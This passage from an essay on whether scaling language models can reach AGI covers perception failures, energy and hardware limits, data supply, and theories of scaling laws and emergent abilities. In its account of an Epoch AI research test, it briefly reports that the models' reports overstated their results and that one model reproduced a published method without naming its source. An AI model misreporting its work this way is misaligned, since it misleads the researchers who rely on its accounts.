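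Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text and symbols, possibly because a model that has misread a picture reasons from the wrong facts. Similarly, in the shell-game experiment in the previous section, models reasoned correctly about swaps that had not happened.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples from a test of what people notice in a scene without trying. In one, the models were shown a photograph of a long shelf of law books and asked whether two more would fit. Two more would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no all three times. Elorian chose these examples because the models fail on them, so they do not show how common such failures are. Leading models did better than people on the spatial questions in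 *FlowBench*, so "visual perception" is too broad a name for whatever ability the models lack.

These results refute the idea that more computation when a model answers will fix every weakness, but they don't refute scaling as a whole, since none of the tests varied model size or the amount of visual training while holding everything else fixed. A critic who thinks vision needs a different architecture would need such an experiment to support that view.

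### Inventing a training method

Invention is a more demanding ability that may need more than scale. AI systems proved important new theorems in 2026, but in mathematics a proof checker can confirm whether an idea works. In machine-learning research, feedback is noisier, and researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a way of improving a model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither model could have seen SDPO, because it was published too recently and they had no internet access.

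Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gains. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35 percent of them, but its method made training much slower. Counting only legitimate improvements at a similar running time, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and their reports overstated the results.

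Newer models, which had probably read about SDPO in training, still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out a known idea, in addition to being short of new ones.

It is harder to say how far short of people the models fell, because SDPO is one published success, chosen after the fact from a large field in which many attempts fail. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either, and a fair comparison would give people the same task and budget. The company Prime Intellect ran a different experiment, in which models also worked without the internet. It found that no run produced a fundamentally new method, but that models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments,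 carried them out and interpreted noisy results.

Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier, so the gap is narrowing. But their test cannot separate the effect of larger models from that of better training. Faisal reports that ARC Prize also plans to test invention, by launching ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones.

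## Physical limits on energy, hardware and data

Even if training could produce every human ability, it would still need energy, chips and data, and some critics argue that these will run out before scaling reaches AGI. Some of the limits they cite come from the laws of physics. Others come from engineering trends, which can speed up or stall, or from economic choices, as when a company stops building larger models because they would cost more than they earn.

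### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Ordinary computer logic erases bits constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate keeps no record of which. In 2012 physicists measured the heat released by erasing a single bit. Most physicists accept the principle, though some critics consider the derivations circular.

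Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* how much more energy-efficient conventional chips could become. Their benchmark was Nvidia's H100, which is no longer the newest AI chip but is still a common unit of computing power. It uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation on 16-bit numbers, about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement because one operation involves many bits. By their rough count, a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. If each erased one bit per operation, the H100 would use about 50,000 times the minimum.

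Conventional chips can't reach that minimum. A transistor that stored a bit with so little energy would often lose the bit to random heat, so reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times more energy. Charging the wires between transistors takes energy too. Allowing for both, Ho and colleagues estimate the limit at about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

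Their estimate assumes that a chip loses nearly all the energy stored in its transistors and wires whenever they switch. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes an alternative, reversible computation, in which the inputs of every step can be reconstructed from its outputs, so the machine doesn't have to erase anything. Circuits that recover their energy in this way are very hard to build, but no known law forbids them. Even without such circuits, Landauer's limit only sets the minimum energy needed to erase each bit, and doesn't limit how many bits a machine can erase if it has enough energy.

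Other physical limits matter even less to this question. Quantum mechanics caps the speed of a computer at about 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule of energy in it, far beyond anything AI developers are considering. The speed of light affects design because light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, so distant parts of a machine have to wait for signals from each other. But people can think even though their nerve signals travel over a million times slower than light.

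### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Comparing it with a chip requires an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of making this estimate. He relied most on estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do. If neurons exchanged 10^14 signals a second, for instance, and modelling each signal took ten operations, the computer would need to perform 10^15 operations per second.

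Carlsmith found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. He gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10^21. Landauer's limit gives some support for that upper figure. At body temperature, 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, so a brain that erases at least one bit for each operation cannot exceed that rate. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus on any of these numbers.

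| Operations per second to match a brain | Brain's efficiency compared with an H100 | H100s needed at full speed | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | About a third | 1/100 of one | 7 watts |
| 10^15 | 36 times better | 1 | 700 watts |
| 10^17 | 3,600 times better | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | 36 million times better | 1 million | 700 megawatts |

According to Epoch AI (2026), the largest known AI data centre had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s by November 2026. At full speed, that one site could perform more operations per second than even the last row requires. Real programs run slower and also need enough memory and fast enough connections, which these figures leave out.

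No law about energy forbids general intelligence, because the human brain already has it and runs on 20 watts. That doesn't show that scaling a language model will produce general intelligence. The brain has a different design, and 20 watts is only the power it uses after evolution and childhood have shaped it. Training a system can take vastly more computation than running it. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

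If the brain does 10^15 operations per second, it does about 6 × 10^23 in its first 20 years. Training Chinchilla, the 2022 language model, took about as many, yet Chinchilla was far less capable than a 20-year-old. If the estimate is right, the person had a better starting point, better data or a better way of learning.

### What it costs to halve the loss

Scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much more computation better prediction requires. In the law Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. To halve the loss, computation must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million.

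The Chinchilla formula gives a much smaller figure, but for the different goal of halving only the loss above a fixed floor. That loss is the sum of two terms, one for model size and one for data. Halving the first takes a model 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times larger, and halving the second takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times more text. Computation grows with the product of model size and data, so halving both terms takes about 90 times more computation, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15. With the constants from the 2024 refit, it takes just under 50 times more.

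The main reason for the difference is that Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it treats all of the loss as removable. His team knew that the trend would have to level off somewhere. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of scaling can halve Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, because the floor is 1.69.

The larger exponent can therefore give a misleading impression of cheap progress. Ninety times more computation takes the predicted loss from 1.94 only to 1.81, a cut of about 6 percent. Kaplan's formula gives a 6 percent cut for about four times more computation, so for the same improvement at this level, Chinchilla's formula is the more pessimistic one. Here is what further halvings would take on the 2022 constants:

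| | Operations | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |
| One halving of the loss above the floor | 5 × 10^25 | 17 trillion | 1.81 |
| Two halvings | 5 × 10^27 | 200 trillion | 1.75 |
| Three halvings | 4 × 10^29 | 2,400 trillion | 1.72 |

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, one halving takes just under three years. Making chips 200 times more efficient, as Ho and colleagues think possible, would allow little more than one halving with the same energy supply.

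Both formulas assume an unlimited supply of fresh text and the best split of computation between model size and training data. A better training method can change them, so they describe an engineering trend rather than a law of nature.

### Dettmers's case that hardware rules out AGI

The best-known argument from hardware comes from a computer scientist who specialises in making models run efficiently. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, complains that people discuss AGI as if computation were an abstract idea. His argument goes roughly like this:

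1. Computation is physical, and moving data to where a chip needs it costs more and more compared with the arithmetic itself.
2. Steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources.
3. Better GPUs used to offset that growth in cost, but they have stopped improving in any way that matters.
4. Scaling therefore has one or two years left before it becomes physically infeasible.
5. True AGI would also have to do physical work, and data for training robots are too expensive to collect.
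6. So AGI, as people usually conceive of it, will not happen.

The first premise is correct. In figures that Ho and colleagues collected, reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 × 10^−12 joules. At that rate, fetching a 16-bit number takes about 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic operation performed on it, so a chip has to reuse each number many times to be efficient. Dettmers remarks that engineers could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip, but couldn't supply them with data. Moving data increases the energy that computation takes, but doesn't set a maximum amount of computation. Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate already includes the energy lost in wires, but mostly in the short wires inside the arithmetic units, so Dettmers could fairly call it optimistic.

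Dettmers also concludes that the transformer is close to physically optimal, but gives no calculation for this. If the brain does 10^15 useful operations per second, it is far more efficient than an H100, so at least one much more efficient physical design exists. Commercial models also still differ in how their response time grows with the length of a text. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that for long texts, GPT-5.6's response time grows with the square of the length, while Claude 5's grows almost in proportion to it.

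The scaling laws support the second premise as far as loss is concerned. But a need for exponential growth stops progress only when the growth stops, so the argument depends on the claim about GPUs. Dettmers dates their peak in performance for the money to around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as moving from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. He is surely right that lowering precision has little left to give, since a number can't have less than one bit. But his claim about GPUs is a forecast about engineering, and it assumes that nobody will find another way to improve them. Dettmers himself expects better connections between chips within racks to bring further gains until 2026 or 2027.

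Dettmers's deadline for scaling is the end of 2027, so events have not yet refuted his prediction, but so far they count against it. In December 2025 he suggested that progress might be reaching a plateau, and within a year AI systems had helped prove new theorems and learned to play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Part of that progress came from reinforcement learning and better software, so it doesn't show that larger pretraining runs were worth their cost.

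The premise about physical work does not count against AGI if AGI means matching people across cognitive tasks. Even on Dettmers's own definition, which includes physical work, much of his case is that household robots would not be worth having, because unloading a dishwasher takes two minutes. That does not show that such robots are impossible.

He also claims that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to support a fetus with a larger brain. If so, the limit comes from human digestion and doesn't apply to data centres.

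Dettmers's own examples weaken his inference from limits on hardware to limits on AGI. He points out that small companies with modest resources have come close to the best models, and warns that research might make huge data centres a liability. If better methods can substitute for chips, a chip shortage could end scaling without putting AGI out of reach.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, answered within a week. According to the summary of his reply in the company's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often achieve only about 20 percent of the arithmetic speed their chips can reach, and models in everyday use often achieve less than 10 percent. He expects further gains from training with 4-bit numbers. He also calls existing models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older hardware and the models did not yet reflect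 clusters of more than 100,000 new chips.

The figures are good evidence against the claim that progress is about to stop, but the remaining gains are limited. Going from 20 percent to perfect utilisation would multiply useful computation by five, which is one year's growth at the recent rate. Four-bit arithmetic is about four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Engineers have matched the loss of 16-bit training by using a 4-bit format for most of a run and switching to 16 bits at the end. That gain therefore looks real, but like the gain from better utilisation, it can happen only once.

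In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 episode of The MAD Podcast, Dettmers and Fu debated, with one emphasising the time and energy needed to move data and the other the hardware's unused capacity. These points partly overlap, since arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data. The question is how much of that waiting better software can remove. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports one case in which programmers increased the output of each chip 110-fold in 26 days without changing the hardware. But they started from a barely working first version, so one can't expect similar gains from mature systems.

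Fu's prediction about larger clusters has held up better than the prediction of a plateau. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with more than 100,000 GPUs, and it was much more capable than the models of 2025, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra chips.

### Power, chips and money

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four possible bottlenecks: electric power, chip production, data and communication delays between chips. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder noted that this would be about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, with power and chip production as the biggest obstacles. By mid-2026, the largest training run of known size was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The projected run would be about 400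 times larger.

If such a run lasted nine months and used 20 percent of its chips' capacity, it would need the equivalent of about 42 million H100s, or 28 times the capacity of the largest existing data centre. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that rate continued, a large enough site would exist in late 2029.

In mid-2026 the largest site had the computing power of 700,000 H100s, drew 1.1 gigawatts and had cost $35 billion. Sixty copies of it, enough for this run, would cost about $2 trillion and draw 66 gigawatts, though newer chips are bringing both figures down. The chips for this run would draw only about 140 megawatts at the efficiency that Ho and colleagues consider the limit for conventional chips.

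Companies are already spending at close to this scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A gigawatt site now takes about two years to build.

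But the fivefold yearly growth in training runs can't continue indefinitely, because the supply of chips is growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the share that the largest run needs doubles every year. Starting from 1 percent, that share would reach 100 percent within seven years. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and Epoch AI has estimated that these two uses and training each take roughly a third of the power.

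So far, developers have made up part of the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI calculates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a team that started later could overtake one that was still training. This limit is economic rather than physical, and leading developers should reach it around 2027.

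Communication delays are closer to a physical limit. Training adjusts a model in steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Adding chips splits each step into smaller pieces, until the chips spend more time exchanging data than calculating. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises Epoch AI's work, training runs become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations on current hardware and reach a "latency wall" at about 2 × 10^31. The speed of light makes some delay unavoidable, but these numbers also depend on today's networks and on how much data a model can usefully process in one step. Training on larger batches would raise these numbers.

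A developer can also stop long before any of these limits if a larger run isn't worth the price. Lockwood (2026), who worked in support of a very large training run, argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that the industry has already learned this. On this account, Microsoft and OpenAI built a massive supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4, the resulting model wasn't very good, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2025. The run was physically possible but wasn't worth the price. Whether later runs are worth it depends on the methods that developers combine with them, and spending plans for 2026 and 2027 suggest that developers expect large returns.

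Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers continued growth in computation, investment, data, hardware and energy feasible. It similarly lists changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

### How much human-written text is left

Text is a different kind of resource because developers can't quickly get much more of it by spending more money. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text to train a model with 15 trillion parameters in one pass, which would take about 3 × 10^28 operations. This is roughly 50 times the computation used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take less than three years at the recent growth rate.

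Developers can extend their supply of text by training on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, though they tested much smaller models. At 20 tokens per parameter, four passes would allow a run of about 4 × 10^29 operations, which is more than Epoch AI expected power and chips to allow by 2030. Developers who use far more tokens per parameter, as many do, would run out of text sooner.

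The sceptic in the dialogue *Will scaling work?* argues that the shortage is much worse, and that scaling to AGI would require 100,000 times more data than is available. Reusing text, adding images and video, and learning more efficiently could not plausibly close a gap of that size. But the figure depends on how low the loss must go before a model matches people, which no one knows. The 2022 Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 1.72 for the run with four passes, within 0.03 of the floor. If the formula held that far beyond the data it was fitted to, the existing text would be enough to learn nearly everything predictable about text of that kind.

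The supply of human text is a real limit on scaling alone, if that strictly means scaling with no new source of data. The limit comes from how much people have written, not from a law of nature. To use it as an argument against AGI, a critic would have to show that matching people requires a larger pretraining run than this text can support.

### What synthetic data and reinforcement learning change

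Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, can relieve the data shortage when something outside the model supplies new information. For example, Dettmers describes in a January 2026 post how a small team trained a programming model with 32 GPUs at first and 96 later. The team picked a function in a working program, told an existing model that there was a bug somewhere beyond that function, and recorded what the model did. Usually there was no bug, but the model found other things to improve. The model then attempted the same change again from a written description, and the team compared the two attempts instead of running tests.

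Asking about 51 types of bug in each function of a 1,000-function program yields 51,000 such recordings, and one GPU can produce 7,000 in only 19 days. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on these recordings, matched its teacher on that program and, with enough data, surpassed it. The teacher had never seen the private code, so the new information came from the code. This is impressive, but it specialises a small model with help from a more capable one, so it doesn't establish that the best models can keep improving on data they generate themselves.

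Reinforcement learning can make a model better than its teacher where software can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics and programming. A model that tries a problem 1,000 times produces 1,000 new examples, so the main limits become computation and the supply of problems with reliable checks. It is much harder to check automatically whether a business plan was wise or a conversation was kind, so human-written text and human judgement remain important in those areas.

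*Slowdown After 2028* makes a pessimistic forecast from the same facts. It projects that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after about 2027 to 2029, just as natural text runs out. Matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. The paper also cites signs that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that pretraining had already created. If that is right, pretraining sets the limit, and the shortage of text matters a great deal. The mathematical results of 2026 make this view of reinforcement learning harder to believe but don't refute it, since a model might already have had the necessary skills and needed only to learn to use them for longer. If AGI does take decades on this forecast, the reason would be the rate at which companies can pay for computation.

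## Whether lower prediction error brings new abilities

Scaling laws predict only loss, so supporters of scaling also need a theory that gives reason to think lower loss will bring the abilities people have. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that evidence could refute the weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law as computation grows. They do not think evidence could refute the usual form of the strong hypothesis, that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls.

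### What could refute each hypothesis

Researchers test the weak hypothesis by fitting a formula to the losses of small models, then training a larger model and checking whether the formula predicts its loss. The hypothesis has done well so far. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a law to models of particle-physics data and predicts to within 1 percent the losses of five larger models trained with up to 113 times more computation. For language models, *Skaling* (2026) modifies the Chinchilla formula and predicts the losses of 112 high-compute runs from lower-compute ones with an average error of 0.60 percent, while the original formula's error is about four times larger.

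A failed prediction would not always refute the hypothesis. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and found that a scaling law appears only after thorough tuning of the training settings. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A supporter could therefore blame a disappointing result on poor tuning, but tuning the model thoroughly would test that explanation.

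Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak hypothesis uninteresting by itself, because few people would care about loss if it were unrelated to ability. The strong hypothesis matters more, but it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what loss, so whenever a model fails at something, a supporter can answer that a larger one might succeed.

Sometimes that answer is right. One test requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the design or the training objective was at fault. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times more computation. Still, nobody had predicted the scale at which a model would succeed, so a failure by PaLM would not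 have refuted the strong hypothesis.

### From prediction to understanding

Supporters do have a reason to expect abilities to follow from prediction. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a 2023 interview that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the idea the compression hypothesis. The full argument goes roughly like this:

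1. A model that predicts new text well must have found regularities in its training text instead of just memorising it.
2. The best account of those regularities includes whatever produced the text, such as physical events and people's beliefs.
3. Training finds that account, or something close to it.
4. A model that has found it can use it for other tasks.

The first step is sound if the test text is new to the model. Prediction and compression are closely linked mathematically, because a better predictor can encode a text in fewer bits. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token corresponds to 2.8 bits, and the floor of 1.69 nats in the 2022 fit corresponds to 2.4 bits.

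The second step, from lower prediction error to new abilities, is plausible if prediction is perfect but much weaker if it is only good. The believer in the dialogue *Will scaling work?* argues that continuing a passage from *The Selfish Gene* requires understanding its view of evolution. But a model can predict most words in the passage from grammar, topic and style, so it can lower its loss a long way without that understanding.

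Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult deduction, and that the probability a model gives the right token in those cases rises from 10 percent to 90 percent. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0002. The gap of 0.25 between Chinchilla's loss and the floor equals over 1,000 improvements of this size. Even a gap of 0.03, which the 2022 formula predicts for a run that uses all the available text four times, equals over 100. So a model could come very close to the floor and still lack many important abilities, or gain one while its loss hardly changed.

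The third step has the least theoretical support. Some supporters appeal to results in learning theory about "simple" models, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that simplicity has a technical meaning there. One common measure is the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. The family of curves sin(ωx) has only one adjustable number, ω, but can do this for arbitrarily many well-chosen points, so it is infinitely complex by this measure. A model that is simple in this sense need not contain a simulation of the world. Experimental results are mixed. As the section on missing abilities described, a transformer trained on Othello moves learned to represent the board, but one that predicted planetary orbits accurately did not learn Newton's law of gravity.

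The sceptic in the dialogue objects to the fourth step, arguing that Einstein was intelligent because he could discover relativity, and that knowing relativity doesn't make someone an Einstein. On this view, the training process is intelligent and the model is only its product. This is a good objection to treating stored knowledge as intelligence. But language models can also learn new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, an ability they acquired by learning to predict text.

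Comparing models with the same loss gives more direct evidence. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture, as long as their pretraining data are the same. Models trained on different data can differ in ability despite having the same loss. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes two models with matching loss and very different abilities. The finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is encouraging for scaling in the strict sense, which keeps the same source of data, but it doesn't establish that any particular ability will appear at a loss that developers can reach.

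### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, Berti and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times more did much better.

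Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the power 20:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Completely correct answers |
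|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The model makes steadily fewer mistakes, but a chart of completely correct answers makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. A small test exaggerates this effect because it can miss rare successes. At an accuracy of 0.50 per token, only about one 20-token answer in a million is completely correct, so the model would almost certainly score zero on a test with 1,000 questions.

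The 2023 paper acknowledges that errors are not independent, but its experiments fit the pattern. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps became smooth improvements. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that gives all-or-nothing credit for multiple-choice answers.

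This is a good reason to think that many jumps are predictable, but a predictable jump can still be real. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a sum with 2,724 instead of 9,724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000, which makes it useless to someone who needs the sum. Wei and colleagues had noted in 2022 that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, but they doubted that it explained every jump, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

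Later work found jumps that remain under smoother scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On several tests, including MMLU, the models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain value, then improved quickly. This value was similar across model sizes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their proposal to define emergence by loss instead of size. This brings the strong hypothesis closer to being testable, because it links an ability to a particular loss. But Du and colleagues identified these values from the test results and did not predict them in advance.

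Chance may also contribute to apparent jumps in ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, differing only in their random starting points and the order of their data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily see a sudden jump. The split remained when the team used a continuous score. A similar split appeared among 80 copies of a small language model after the researchers reset their last layers and trained them further.

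If large models behave the same way, a good forecast would give the probability that a model acquires an ability, not just a score. But repeating large training runs hundreds of times would cost too much, so nobody knows how much chance affects the results at that scale.

Berti and colleagues also report that Sun and Wang analyzed 5,755 models on public leaderboards and found no sharp jump on any of 12 tests. This is weaker evidence against emergence than it seems, because the leaderboards mix models with different designs and training data, so sharp jumps at different sizes could average out to a smooth curve.

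### Two theories of why scaling laws hold

None of these experiments explains why loss falls as a power law. According to *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective* (2024), most explanations start from either the dimension of the data or the skills that prediction requires.

The first approach relies on the fact that data often vary in fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph may have a million pixels, but if the photographs in a set differ only in the angle and brightness of one lamp, two numbers identify each one. In mathematical terms, the photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that a network in effect divides such a surface into cells and uses a linear approximation within each one. They assumed that the number of cells is proportional to the number of parameters, N.

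Halving the width of every cell cuts the error to about a quarter and the squared error to about a sixteenth. But on a surface of d dimensions, halving the width takes 2^d times as many cells, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in 12. The loss above the floor therefore falls roughly as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of cells.

This theory predicts the exponent from the dimension of the data, which researchers can measure separately. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the prediction for small networks trained on artificial data whose dimension they could control. For language, Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would imply that the data has about 12 dimensions. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* points out that a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious surface of this kind, so the theory may not apply to text.

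Even where it applies, the theory only describes how precisely a network approximates one fixed pattern. It doesn't predict which tasks greater precision makes possible, or how the network will behave on cases unlike its training data. General intelligence requires the ability to cope with such cases.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the other theory in 2023. They assume that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network learns the most frequently needed ones first. The derivation has four steps:

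1. Rank the skills by how often a token requires them, and suppose that the frequency of skill number k is proportional to 1/k^(1+α).
2. A network with N parameters has room for a number of skills proportional to N.
3. The loss above the floor is proportional to the combined frequency of the skills it has not learned, which works out as N^(−α).
4. If data are the bottleneck, the network learns only the skills that occur often enough in its D tokens of text. The number of these grows as D^(1/(1+α)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

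The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the exponent for parameters. The 2022 Chinchilla fit gave α = 0.34, so the data exponent should be 0.25, which is quite close to the fitted value of 0.28. The 2024 refit gave α = 0.35, so the data exponent should be 0.26, but the fitted value was 0.37, which is larger than the parameter exponent. This better fit counts against the simplest version of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also notes that one of its assumptions, that learning time is inversely proportional to a skill's frequency, makes sense only for stochastic gradient descent, a basic training algorithm.

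The theory explains how average loss can fall smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly, since the loss is averaged over many skills. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) suggests that even a sudden skill can develop gradually, as its models slowly built up useful internal features before they abruptly mastered a task. The theory also matters for the shortage of text because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains, training on the same text again does not add new rare skills to that text.

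The theory doesn't list the skills, so it can't establish that general intelligence is among them. An ability that matters greatly to people might appear very late if predicting text rarely requires it. With α = 0.34, learning a skill 1,000 times further down the ranking would take 1,000 times as many parameters and about 10,000 times as much text. If prediction never requires the ability, nothing in training would lead the network to learn it. Researchers could use the theory to predict when a skill would appear if they could identify the skill and measure how often text requires it before any model had learned it.

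In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) give the most precise prediction of an exponent. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict when more of the preceding text is visible. From these two measurements alone, they calculate how fast loss falls as data grow. Their predictions closely match experiments on two collections of text. They write that no earlier theory could do this for any modern language model. Their result explains why the weak hypothesis holds in the cases they tested, but it predicts only loss, so it is not evidence for or against the strong hypothesis.

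### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

Researchers can also try to predict test scores without explaining them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation. Performance on individual problems did not always improve steadily.

Such forecasts did worse in wider tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. Measuring loss on a different collection of text could reverse which of two training sets appeared better.

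In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found one reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent and the most likely wrong answer 30 percent. A larger model might give them 45 and 50 percent. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did, but it chooses the wrong one. Forecasters therefore need to predict what happens to the wrong answers too, even if the scoring gives partial credit.

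More recent methods have done better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict scores directly from computation, C, with the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α

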